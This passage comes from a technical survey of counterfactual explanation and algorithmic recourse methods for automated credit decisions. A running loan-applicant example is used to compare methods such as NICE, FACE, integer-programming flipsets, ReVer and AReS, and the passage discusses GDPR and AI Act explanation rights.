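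NICE rejects records 4 and 5 as models for Ana and uses record 6. Savings of 6 would raise her score by 3, to 1, and debt of 8 would raise it by 2, to 0. Either change would get her approved, but the savings change raises her score more, so the advice is to save another 3 thousand and leave the debt alone. That is a thousand more than she needs to save, because NICE can only change her savings to the value in record 6.

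The mixed record also has no observed outcome, unlike a real neighbour. Record 6 repaid with savings of 6 and debt of 8, but no borrower under 30 in the table has savings of 6 and debt of 12.

To measure this loss, the researchers trained a neural network and a random forest on each of 40 data sets and generated 160,000 explanations with ten methods. They also checked how often a change that produced the desired outcome with one classifier did so with the other. Such agreement matters because a lender may have replaced its classifier by the time Ana has saved the money.

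| Method | Working change found (network, forest) | Also satisfies the other classifier (network, forest) |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, whole neighbour | 100%, 100% | 94.3%, 80.9% |
| What-If Tool | 100%, 100% | 85.6%, 78.7% |
| NICE, typical records | 100%, 100% | 81.3%, 69.6% |
| NICE, fewest changes | 100%, 100% | 68.3%, 64.4% |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 62.7%, 48.3% | 43.4%, 40.4% |

The What-If Tool copies the nearest record that the classifier puts in the other class, whether or not the classifier is right about that record. It also scales distances slightly differently. Its lower figures probably reflect mistakes like the one on record 5.

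The unaltered neighbour is the most dependable recommendation but requires the most change. No setting of NICE is best for both dependability and small changes.

Keane and Smyth's method did much worse here than in their own test, scoring 62.7 and 48.3 per cent instead of nearly 94. Brughmans and colleagues reimplemented it because no Python code was publicly available, and they used different data sets. It's hard to say which difference mattered more. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) see this as a general problem, since studies of counterfactuals use different data splits, classifiers and measures. Their library runs many methods through the same tests, which measure, among other things, how often a method finds an answer and how realistic the answer is.

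NICE always finds a change because it can fall back on copying the whole neighbour. But this guarantee holds only if every attribute may change, including age. This doesn't matter for Ana. NICE counts a change of category as a distance of 1, while copying record 6 has a distance of 0.63, so it picks record 6 over record 9, the older borrower with her exact savings and debt. A lender who wants to rule out age changes for everybody has to restrict the neighbours to the applicant's age band. If nobody in that band both repaid and passes the classifier, NICE finds no change.

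These methods are now fast enough to use. Finding the nearest case to copy whole took an average of 3.7 milliseconds with the neural network, and the slowest version of NICE took 2.1 seconds with the forest. DiCE, which searches by optimisation, took more than two minutes with the network, though it ran without access to the classifier's internal workings, which slows it down.

### Getting there in small steps

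Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, object that a person may have no realistic way to reach a target that is itself realistic. For example, a low-skilled mortgage applicant may be told to double their salary, which would first require learning new skills. Their program therefore looks for a chain of past records, each close to the next, that leads from the applicant's current situation to one that would be approved.

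It treats the records as points on a map and joins two points if they are close enough and the move between them is possible. A user can forbid moves, such as growing younger or getting divorced. (The printed pseudocode drops a link only if the records are far apart *and* the move is possible, so a programmer should follow the written description instead.) Each link has a length:

length = −log(density halfway between the two records) × distance between them

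Density is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how common similar records are. A step through an area with density 0.01 counts as twice as long as an equal step through an area with density 0.1, because each step's length is multiplied by −log(density), which is 4.6 for the first area and 2.3 for the second. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, then finds the shortest chain to any record that the classifier accepts with enough confidence.

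Suppose Ana can take steps of up to 3 thousand, counting savings and debt together. Her route to record 6 is:

1. savings 4, debt 11 (record 3)
2. savings 5, debt 9 (record 5)
3. savings 6, debt 8 (record 6)

This is more useful to Ana than a bare target because she can see what to aim for first. But FACE would stop at record 5, the first position the lender approves, even though that borrower defaulted. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that an applicant who is barely approved in an uncertain area may later default. The user can guard against this by requiring more confidence. For example, a minimum score of 2 would send Ana on to record 6.

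Record 8 cannot be reached on this map because its nearest neighbour is 11 thousand away. That result seems right for someone in Ana's position.

At first, Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated FACE only on a small artificial data set and on images of handwritten digits, where a chain of real images turned a zero into an eight. FACE is also hard to scale. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that one widely available version needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records. At eight bytes per pair, 100,000 records would need about 80 gigabytes, so the paper's experiments ran FACE on a sample of the data. A sample can leave out the intermediate records that a route depends on. For example, without record 3, Ana's map has no route to any approved position.

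Checking density at one point per step is also an approximation, since a step can start and end among many records but cross a gap between them. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) notes that FACE approximates density this way in practice, and builds on FACE by using a Bayesian network, which models how attributes depend on each other, and path-planning methods.

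The larger problem is that each stop on the route is a different borrower. Records 3, 5 and 6 show that young borrowers with those savings and debts exist, but not that anyone moved from one position to the next.

### The borrower behind the advice

Copying a single person raises the same doubt more sharply. The borrower in record 6 may have borrowed 8 thousand from the start and never owed 12 thousand, or they may have inherited money or had parents who paid the rent. The table records only their final position, so Ana can't tell which. Advice from a real case is at least possible for someone, while a point found by an optimiser may not be possible for anyone. Ana still has to judge whether the advice is possible for her.

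Brughmans and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations can justify a decision without disclosing private data. This is doubtful when the explanation is an unaltered neighbour, because that neighbour is someone's actual record. Ana would learn little about the other borrower from an age band and two amounts. But records in the German credit data have 20 attributes, and someone who knew the borrower might recognise the record and learn the rest, including whether they had repaid. An applicant could also collect many people's records by submitting invented applications.

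Showing only the values that need to change reduces the exposure. With NICE, Ana would see one number from record 6, and with a cluster average she would see no individual borrower's numbers. Either choice weakens the reason for copying a real borrower.

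## Computing recourse from the classifier itself

A program computes recourse for Ana by searching the lender's formula itself, so she doesn't need an earlier borrower to copy. This approach began with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who asked in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* what organisations should tell people about automated decisions under European data protection law. Ustun and colleagues then turned to fairness, arguing that applicants who cannot change a model's decision have no influence over something that affects their livelihood.

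### What the law requires lenders to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to a general description of the system, which a lender could put in a privacy notice. The regulation mentions explaining a particular decision only in a non-binding recital in the preamble. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that organisations give explanations whether or not the law requires them, in a simple form such as "You earned £30,000 and we refused the loan; at £45,000 we would have granted it." The lender can say this without explaining a model with millions of weights, and the applicant can use it to understand the decision, contest it, or decide what to change before applying again.

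In 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, read the law more generously in case C-203/22, which its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied, clear enough to show which of their data was used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the wording doesn't make it compulsory. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

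The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Someone seriously affected by a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system can demand an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The GDPR's rules are mainly about decisions that a computer makes alone, so Article 86 probably matters most when a member of staff makes the final decision.

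It is not entirely clear when people will be able to use Article 86. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date seems unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, also treats dates that the amendments don't address as unchanged. But the right depends on a high-risk classification, so it may be hard to use before the classification rules apply. The amended act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, and a lender with an old scoring system might rely on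 that.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reason for the refusal. Ustun and colleagues want lenders to print, in the same notice, a list of changes that would get the applicant approved.

None of these rules requires a lender to find something that Ana can do, so the lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she were 30.

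### The nearest point with a different decision

Wachter and colleagues look for an altered record *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ( *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ )² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* holds Ana's present values, *f* is the classifier's output, *y*′ is the output she wants and *d* is a distance. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises moving far from her present values. λ sets the weight of the first term. The program finds the best *x*′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

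Suppose the target is a score of 0, the distance is in thousands, and only Ana's savings can change. With λ at 0.25 or below, the best answer is to change nothing. At λ = 1, it is to save 1.5 thousand, which gives a score of −0.5. The amount rises to 1.95 thousand at λ = 10 and 1.995 thousand at λ = 100. It approaches 2 thousand but never reaches it, so a program that stops when the score is close enough to the target could give Ana advice that still gets her refused. Setting the target slightly above the cut-off avoids this.

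The choice of distance matters more. Minimizing the sum of the squared changes, in thousands, would have Ana save 1.6 thousand and pay off 0.8 thousand, because squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones. Wachter and colleagues instead add up the absolute changes, which tends to leave most attributes unchanged. They divide each change by the attribute's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the records from the attribute's median. In the lender's table this is 1 thousand for savings and 2 thousand for debt. Saving 2 thousand then gives a distance of 2/1 = 2, and paying off 4 thousand gives 4/2 = 2. Every mixture of the two that just reaches the cut-off also gives 2, so Ana's advice would depend on where the program started its search.

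Wachter and colleagues start the optimiser from several random points because it can get stuck where every small step makes things worse, even though a better answer lies farther away. They keep the best result or show several.

The researchers tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. For each of five students, the method computed changes that would bring the predicted grade to the average. With plain squared distance, the answers included meaningless race values between 0 and 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an average of 8.4. With the weighted absolute distance, the method kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam score. For the two black students, it also changed their race to white.

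A counterfactual that changes race is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. One that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way of changing the decision.

Ustun and colleagues object that the method can recommend changing an attribute that nobody can change, and the law-school result supports this objection. They also write that it considers only changes seen in the training data. This seems to be a mistake, since the optimiser can return any values, which is how it produced a grade average of 8.4.

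### Only permitted changes

Ustun and colleagues deal with linear classifiers, like the lender's formula, and begin with a list of permitted changes for each flexible attribute. For attribute *j*, the permitted changes are *a*ⱼ₁, *a*ⱼ₂ and so on, each with a cost *c*ⱼₖ. The variable *v*ⱼₖ is 1 if the person makes that change and 0 if not, and *u*ⱼ is 1 if the attribute stays as it is. The program solves

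minimise Σⱼ Σₖ *c*ⱼₖ *v*ⱼₖ

subject to

- Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *a*ⱼ ≥ −(present score)
- *a*ⱼ = Σₖ *a*ⱼₖ *v*ⱼₖ for every flexible attribute
- *u*ⱼ + Σₖ *v*ⱼₖ = 1 for every flexible attribute

The first condition requires the changes, multiplied by the classifier's weights *w*ⱼ, to make up the shortfall. The other two allow at most one change per attribute. Stable attributes have no variables, so the program can't change them.

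Ana's score is 2 below the cut-off. Each extra thousand of savings adds 1 to her score, and each thousand cut from her debt adds 0.5. With cost measured in thousands, the cheapest change is to raise her savings from 3 to 5 thousand, which costs 2 and brings her exactly to the cut-off.

Because this is an integer programme, a standard solver can find the smallest permitted change that works or prove that none exists. In the researchers' tests, either result took less than a tenth of a second. Wachter and colleagues' method gives no such proof, since its optimiser may miss a change that exists. Users can add further conditions, for example that a degree can be gained but not lost, or that at most one of several attributes may change. Salazar and colleagues solve a similar programme for support vector machines.

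To produce a list, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, the program solves the problem, forbids the combination of attributes it has just used, and solves again. In steps of a thousand, Ana's list is:

| Change | Savings afterwards | Debt afterwards | Cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 2 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Save 1 and pay off 2 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Pay off 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Saving 2 and paying off 1 would also cost 3 and leave her half a point above the cut-off, but the program returns only one answer for each combination of attributes.

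Ustun and colleagues warn that a short list like this can mislead by leaving things out. If Ana reads only the first line and her debt grows by a thousand while she saves, she will score −0.5 and the lender will refuse her again. A lender could also print which attributes must not get worse, or recommend a little more than the minimum change.

### Three experiments on credit data

An auditor can check a classifier before anyone uses it by solving the same program for every person the classifier would reject. Ustun and colleagues did this on three credit data sets.

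The first dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers. The researchers trained nine versions of a linear model, varying how strongly a penalty pushed the model to use few attributes. The penalty hardly changed the error rate, but it changed recourse a great deal. With a small penalty, every rejected customer had a way to approval. With larger penalties, some had none, and for those who did, the largest shift they had to make in any one attribute rose from a median of 20 percentiles to 39. The customers with no way to approval were blocked by one attribute, whether they had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with whether they had defaulted *recently* would give them a way to approval.

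A lender can learn this easily, and it is useful because someone choosing a model by its error rate alone would not notice the difference.

The second experiment concerns young adults like Ana, who often have too little credit history to appear in a lender's data. The researchers trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same people without the 14,380 who were under 35, and set both to approve a tenth of applicants. Young adults' median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. For most of them, approval under the second model was possible in theory but hard to achieve in practice.

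One published list of recommended changes for a 28-year-old includes raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. The researchers had marked everything except age and number of dependants as changeable. The program is guaranteed to recommend only permitted changes, but those changes may still be silly.

The third experiment used the 1,000 German credit records and left sex out of the model. The cost of recourse still differed between men and women with the same true outcome and a similar predicted risk. One woman had asked for $7,432 over 36 months, and one of her options for reversing the decision was to borrow $912 over 7 months and get a telephone. That loan would be much smaller and shorter than the one she wanted.

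### Several answers instead of one

Ana may prefer one item on her list for reasons that no cost function includes. In their description of the *counterfactuals* software package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) argue for giving people several counterfactuals because a set is more likely to contain one that suits them.

Wachter and colleagues' method can produce a set of counterfactuals by keeping the results of different random starts. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) mention two other methods in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, though their own method writes recourse as rules for whole groups. Mothilal and colleagues use gradient descent, which follows the slope of the classifier's output. Dandl and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate answers and keeps the better ones.

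The genetic algorithm scores each candidate on four measures: how far its prediction is from the desired one, how far it is from the person's present record, how many attributes it changes, and how far it is from real records. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on all four and better on at least one, and returns the rest, called a Pareto set. Because it doesn't add the scores together, nobody has to choose weights for them in advance.

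For Ana, this gives an odd result. Among changes in whole thousands that get her approved and keep her age fixed, only two candidates remain if realism is measured by distance to the nearest record. One is to save 2 thousand, which is nearest to her present record and changes one attribute. The other is to copy record 5, with savings of 5 and debt of 9, which is a larger change but matches a real borrower (who defaulted). Paying off 4 thousand of debt is excluded because saving 2 thousand is better on distance and realism and equal on the other two measures. If Ana would rather pay off debt, the set doesn't contain the option she wants, but the flipset does, because it lists the smallest change for each combination of attributes.

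Diversity therefore has to mean something particular. For advice, different *attributes* seem a better guide than different trade-offs among a researcher's measures.

### When no permitted change helps

Suppose Ana can save at most 1 thousand more and pay off at most 1 thousand of her debt in the next year. If she moves in whole thousands, the positions open to her, called her reachable set, are savings of 3 or 4 with debt of 11 or 12. The best of these scores 4 − 5.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the lender will refuse her whatever she does in that time. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, call this a fixed prediction. Checking every reachable position proves that a prediction is fixed for any kind of classifier, provided the set is small enough to check in full.

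Ustun and colleagues show that a linear classifier can't produce fixed predictions if it uses only changeable attributes and doesn't give everybody the same answer. The same is true if its attributes have no limits and at least one is changeable. The lender's formula meets this second condition if savings have no upper limit, but only because an applicant under 30 who owes 100 thousand could get approved by saving 49 thousand. A proof of "no recourse" is only meaningful if the assumed limits on what people can do are realistic. If they are too loose, everyone appears to have recourse, and if they are too tight, the lender may wrongly tell people that they have none.

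Checking people one at a time also doesn't show whether future applicants will have recourse. Under the same limits of 1 thousand each, all six borrowers in the lender's table who are under 30 and have savings of at least 4 either pass already or could pass within the year. A new applicant in this group with savings of 4 and debt of 14 could not, since the best reachable score is 5 − 6.5 + 1 = −0.5. Concluding from the table that everyone in the group can pass would be what Lawless and colleagues call a blindspot. A loophole is the opposite mistake, reporting that nobody in a group has recourse when someone does.

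The ReVer program checks whole groups, including people who appear in no data set. It looks for a confined region, a box of attribute values in which every possible person has a fixed prediction. For the lender, one such box is "under 30, savings of at most 3, debt of at least 12". After a year, savings are at most 4 and debt is at least 11, so approval would require 4 − 5.5 + 1 ≥ 0, or −0.5 ≥ 0, which is impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any set of linear conditions without a solution can be combined into a contradiction like this one. ReVer searches for the largest box and its contradiction together, and took under five seconds on average.

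The researchers grouped the people in three data sets by traits that can't change, such as age and sex, and compared ReVer's answers with the answers they got by checking only the people in the training data.

| Data set | Groups | Everyone has recourse | Nobody has recourse | Blindspots when checking known people | Loopholes when checking known people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 155 | 54.2% | 0.0% | 37.4% | 0.6% |
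| Financial distress | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.1% |
| Twitter bots | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

On the home-equity data, checking known people wrongly cleared more than a third of the groups. In the bot data, 20 per cent is only four groups, so that row is weak evidence. The interests are also reversed for bots, because a site would welcome fixed predictions that leave malicious accounts no way to look human.

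ReVer needs only the classifier and a description of the people it might classify, not personal data. The researchers used it on a published scoring system from Pennsylvania that predicts reoffending from 37 attributes and labels people low-risk if they score under 5 points. They allowed everything except age and sex to change, including criminal history, and found two confined regions. One was men aged 21 to 25, who can't get the low-risk label even with the cleanest possible record. Anyone with the scoring sheet could have discovered this before a court used the system.

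The method works for linear classifiers. Lawless and colleagues expect the problem to become too large for forests of trees, although the exact solvers for forests can still handle one person at a time.

### What the guarantee covers

If Ana raises her savings to 5 and nothing else changes, the current classifier will approve her. Methods based on past records cannot guarantee this. The guarantee covers only the current classifier's decision, not whether she would repay, and the lender may replace the classifier while she saves.

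Proving that a change is the easiest one available requires the classifier's weights. Wachter and colleagues' optimiser needs to know how the output responds to small changes in each input. The lender can compute this easily, but an outsider would have to submit many slightly different applications to estimate it. The phrase "without opening the black box" in their paper's title therefore means that the applicant doesn't have to understand the classifier, though the program still has to use it. For non-linear classifiers, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear model to inputs close to the applicant's. That may find a change that works, but it can't prove that none exists.

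Lenders have a reason to dislike exact answers, because applicants can use them to work out the scoring formula. Ana's list contains "save 2" and "pay off 4". Both changes bring her exactly to the cut-off, so a thousand saved must be worth twice a thousand paid off, and she can then work out the constant. One refused applicant who guesses that the formula is linear can thus recover all of it for people under 30, and one refused applicant over 30 could add the bonus for age. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort in Germany to reconstruct the Schufa credit score. Rounding the amounts up would make the formula harder to recover and give Ana a safety margin, but she would be told to save more than she needs to.

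### Attributes are not actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that attributes do not map neatly onto actions. A program changes a number in a record, but a person's actions may change several numbers at once or affect them only indirectly. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a woman at risk of diabetes whose score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3, but she cannot directly set her insulin to that level.

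In Ana's case, the mismatch distorts the costs. Her list gives saving 2 thousand half the cost of paying off 4 thousand, as though these took two kinds of effort. If she takes a second job, the effort is in earning the money, which she can then use for either. Saving 2 thousand gets her approved, while putting the same amount toward the debt gets her halfway. If the debt carries a high interest rate, paying it off would probably leave her better off, but the lowest-cost recourse is to save instead.

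Better constraints solve part of the problem. Lawless and colleagues let the user link attributes, so that lengthening the account history raises age by the same amount, and someone without a job has no working hours. Such links work when the connection is certain, but they can't express that a new job *usually* pays more, which requires a causal model of how the attributes influence each other. The influence tables that Jiang and colleagues asked experts to fill in in 2005 were an early, rougher attempt at such a model, with actions as the rows.

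Dandl and colleagues reply with a weaker claim. They accept that counterfactuals without causal knowledge are generally unsuitable as recourse, because income, for example, doesn't rise without other things changing too, but they think counterfactuals can still suggest a direction. For Ana, more savings and less debt would be a reasonable suggestion, but she could have guessed it.

Wachter and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that an explanation can be useful without a causal model, and the objection doesn't apply to one of the uses they describe, which is checking the data for errors. Suppose the lender's file puts Ana's debt at 12 thousand when she actually owes 8 thousand. The third line of her list shows that she would have been approved with a debt of 8 thousand, so the error caused her rejection. She can send in a bank statement instead of paying off debt.

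## Choosing a method: one applicant and the published tests

The methods recommend quite different changes for Ana. The table lists them from lowest to highest cost, where cost is the change in savings plus the change in debt. The last column shows how many of the three under-30 borrowers nearest to her new position repaid, with two numbers where a tie for third nearest affects the count.

| Advice | Where it comes from | Savings, debt afterwards | Cost (thousands) | Lender's score | Nearest three who repaid |
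|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 1 | copying record 4, the cheapest role model | 4, 12 | 1 | −1, refused | 1 |
| Save 2 | cheapest recourse; action rule or decision tree that raises savings | 5, 12 | 2 | 0, approved | 1 |
| Save 3 | NICE | 6, 12 | 3 | 1, approved | 1 or 2 |
| Pay off 3 | action rule that lowers debt | 3, 9 | 3 | −0.5, refused | 0 or 1 |
| Pay off 4 | last line of the recourse list | 3, 8 | 4 | 0, approved | 1 |
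| Save 2 and pay off 3 | action rule with both changes; DAKAR; FACE with no minimum score | 5, 9 | 5 | 1.5, approved | 1 |
| Save 3 and pay off 4 | copying record 6 | 6, 8 | 7 | 3, approved | 2 |

Saving 2 thousand is the smallest change that gets the loan, but only one of the three nearest borrowers repaid. Copying record 6 is the only advice here that clearly passes both checks, but it requires the largest change.

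The action rule with both changes does worse in the last column than its 75 per cent repayment rate suggests. Three of the four borrowers in its "after" group repaid, but if Ana made only the minimum changes the rule requires, she would have exactly the savings and debt of record 5, who defaulted. The rule gives the same 75 per cent for everyone in the group, from record 5 at its edge to record 8 with savings of 15.

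A program could search for the cheapest position that passes both checks. In whole thousands, and ignoring positions where a tie decides, Ana would need to pay off 5 thousand. Her score would be 0.5, and two of her three nearest neighbours would have repaid. But all three would be 4 thousand away from her, so their outcomes would be poor evidence about a borrower with savings of 3 and debt of 7. A change to one record can also alter the results in the last column. If the borrower in record 5 had repaid, saving 2 and paying off 3 would have passed both checks, also for 5 thousand.

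The table omits selected association and subgroup rules because they describe Ana's group but don't give her a new position. A prepared list could lead to a different kind of advice, such as finding a guarantor, which doesn't change any of the numbers in her application.

### Who acts, and on what evidence

| Method | Who usually acts | Evidence | What it guarantees | Who gets no advice | What it needs |
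|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared actions | organisation | expert judgement and past outcomes | an expert thought the action possible | cases that match nothing on the list | experts to write and update the list |
| Selected association or subgroup rules | organisation | past outcomes | the outcome was common in the group | people outside the chosen groups | someone to read the rules and think of an action |
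| Action rules | organisation | past outcomes | enough past records match each half | people who fit no rule | a list of flexible attributes |
| Search of a decision tree or rule set | organisation | a model of past outcomes | for a single tree, the highest predicted profit | people for whom no move pays | costs and the value of a good outcome |
| Nearest desirable case | either | past outcomes | a real person has held the position | people with no successful case that shares their stable values | past records and a distance |
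| Exact recourse | person | the classifier's decisions | approval by the present classifier at the lowest cost | people with fixed predictions | the classifier and a cost for each change |

The lender does the computing in every row, even for recourse, because Ana has neither its records nor its formula. She also depends on the lender to choose the costs. The lender can run most of these methods on its own decisions instead of on outcomes by replacing the outcome column, so it should first decide whether the advice is meant to get Ana approved or to help her repay.

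Recourse gives each applicant the changes that are easiest for her, so a thousand applicants can get a thousand different lists, more than any manager could review. A rule is easier to review because everyone in a group gets the same advice, but that advice will be too much for some of them and too little for others. *Mathematical optimization modelling for group counterfactual explanations* (Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Morales, 2024) extends the optimisation from single records to groups.

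In tests by Furman and colleagues in 2026, counterfactual methods took from under a second to about eight minutes. Eight minutes would be too long for a lender that wants to answer applicants while they wait.

### The nearest support vector against an optimised counterfactual

Salazar and colleagues tested an old idea against a new one. The old one was Yang and Cheng's, copying the nearest support vector. The new one was their integer programme for a support vector machine, which makes the weighted sum of squared changes as small as possible, subject to

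*w* · *x*′ + *b* ≥ 1

Here *x*′ is the changed record, and *w* and *b* are the machine's coefficients. The machine gives the favourable prediction at a score of 0, but the programme requires at least 1, the edge of the machine's margin. This puts *x*′ at least 1/‖*w*‖ from the boundary in a straight line, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*, so a person who misses *x*′ by less than that distance still gets the favourable prediction.

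If the lender applied the same requirement to its formula, with equal weights, Ana would have to save 2.4 thousand and pay off 1.2 thousand. Her finances could then shift by almost 0.9 thousand in any direction before the lender refused her, whereas the smallest change that gets her approved leaves no margin.

The programme has several optional versions. One uses a distance that accounts for attributes that rise and fall together. Another keeps every attribute within a set distance of a typical favourable record. A third sums the absolute changes so that fewer attributes change.

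The researchers ran the programme on the Pima Indians diabetes data, which record measurements such as glucose, insulin, blood pressure and body mass index. Its advice for one high-risk patient was to lower glucose from 171 to 135 and body mass index from 33 to 25. The advice for all three published patients also included slightly higher blood pressure and insulin. Salazar and colleagues consider the results favourable because body mass index and glucose become healthier, but a doctor would hardly recommend raising blood pressure.

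They then compared the average cost of the changes, using two of the percentile measures described earlier (lower is cheaper):

| Method | Largest percentile shift | Log percentile shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest support vector | 38.88 | 4.42 |
| Programme, basic version | 46.85 | 6.65 |
| Programme, with correlations | 46.68 | 6.96 |
| Programme, near a typical record | 46.83 | 7.04 |
| Programme, few changes and correlations | 65.46 | 2.95 |
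| DiCE | 78.21 | 12.35 |

Salazar and colleagues conclude that their approach outperforms the standard ones. It clearly beat DiCE, but the nearest support vector required smaller shifts than the basic programme on both measures. Only the version with few changes beat the nearest support vector, and only on the log measure. Its largest shift was much bigger.

One reason may be that the programme minimises squared distance, so it won't necessarily do well on percentiles. The support vectors may also look better than they are. When the classes overlap, some support vectors have the good outcome but lie on the wrong side of the boundary, as record 4 does for the lender. Copying one takes only a small change, but may not alter the prediction. Salazar and colleagues report the size of the changes but not the success rates, so the table can't show how often this happened. They also don't give the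 number of patients behind the averages.

The third measure is the distance from a changed record to the closest real patient, counting only the attribute on which the two differ most. It was between 23 and 25 percentiles for every method that computes a new record, including the version that stays close to a typical record. It is zero for a copied support vector, because the support vector is a real patient.

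### Where action rules and recourse meet

In 2020 Sýkora and Kliegr presented action rules as counterfactual explanations. But action rules learned from past outcomes, such as survival on the *Titanic*, don't explain a classifier, because no classifier produced those outcomes. To explain a classifier, one would have to mine rules from its decisions.

In the lender's table, the formula refuses the four under-30s with low savings and high debt and approves the four with high savings and low debt. Ana's three action rules, mined from these decisions, each have a confidence of 100 per cent instead of 56. Yet if Ana follows the rule that only lowers debt, the formula still refuses her, because everyone it approved at low debt also had high savings. A rule with 100 per cent confidence can therefore still fail for a particular person.

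AReS, which Rawal and Lakkaraju published in the same year, avoids this by testing the change on each person. Its rules have an outer condition that describes a group, such as foreign workers, and inner rules that replace one set of attribute values with another. This is nearly the form of an action rule, with the group as the stable part and the replacement as the flexible part. AReS also builds its candidate conditions with Apriori, but it puts the new values into each refused person's record, runs the classifier and counts the remaining refusals. Rawal and Lakkaraju don't mention action rules in their account of earlier work.

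AReS balances wrong recommendations, the number of people covered, the difficulty of changing the attributes and the size of the changes. It also limits the length of the summary, which Rawal and Lakkaraju capped at 20 rules in their experiments. The search for the best summary is approximate, and they prove that, if everyone has some way to approval, the share of people who get wrong advice is at most 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how close the search is guaranteed to come to the best summary. With three limits on length, their formula puts ρ just under 0.19. The guarantee allows wrong advice for about 81 per cent of people, so the case for AReS depends on its results in practice.

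The lender could face the same trade-off. The rule "If you are under 30, raise your savings to 5" would get two of the four refused borrowers in the table approved. "Raise your savings to 6" would get all four approved, but Ana would save a thousand more than she needs to.

Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS with FACE, which follows a chain of past records, and with Ustun and colleagues' integer programme. For classifiers that aren't linear, they ran the programme on linear approximations. On the German credit data, the advice reversed the refusal for these shares of people:

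| Classifier | Integer programme | FACE | AReS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Neural network | 10.3% or 48.7%, depending on the approximation | 50.3% | 78.2% |
| Random forest | 26.3% or 16.0% | 31.3% | 39.9% |

The exact method performs best where it applies directly but poorly where it works on an approximation. All the figures for the random forest are low, and a lender that uses a forest would now do better with an exact solver for tree ensembles. AReS also had the lowest average cost in every test, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers drew the difficulty of each attribute at random and averaged the costs only over people for whom the advice worked.

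*Regional rules.* Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, recommend a range of values instead of a single point. Their method first looks for the smallest set of attributes worth changing. It holds all the others at the person's values and estimates, with a random forest, how often the desired result occurs:

CDP = *P*( desired result | attributes outside the set stay as they are )

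If the probability is high enough, the method looks for the largest range of new values that keeps the desired result likely. A regional rule does the same for a group of similar people.

The method can work from outcomes as well as decisions. Changing only savings gives Ana a CDP of 0.25, because one in four under-30s with high debt repaid. Changing only debt also gives 0.25. Letting both change gives 0.5, because four of the eight under-30s repaid. The method would therefore pick both attributes, which action-rule confidence could not do. But with the cut-off of 0.9 used in the experiments, Ana would get no advice.

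Amoukou and Brunel compared their rules with AReS and with counterfactual explanation trees (CET), which divide people with a decision tree and give each leaf one action. The classifier was a boosted ensemble of trees. Each cell below gives the share of successful changes in the two directions, from one class to the other and back:

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
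| Local rules | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% | 100%, 90% |
| Regional rules | 89%, 90% | 99%, 99% | 90%, 98% |
| AReS | 63%, 34% | 73%, 60% | 98%, 100% |
| CET | 100%, 21% | 84%, 100% | 85%, 98% |

AReS gave advice for 43, 44 and 81 per cent of people on the three data sets, against 100, 70 and 100 per cent for regional rules. Amoukou and Brunel think AReS does worse because it must divide numerical values into bins. Using few bins makes the advice crude, but adding more slows the search. In its favour, AReS usually changed a single attribute on the diabetes and reoffending data, while the regional rules changed two to four.

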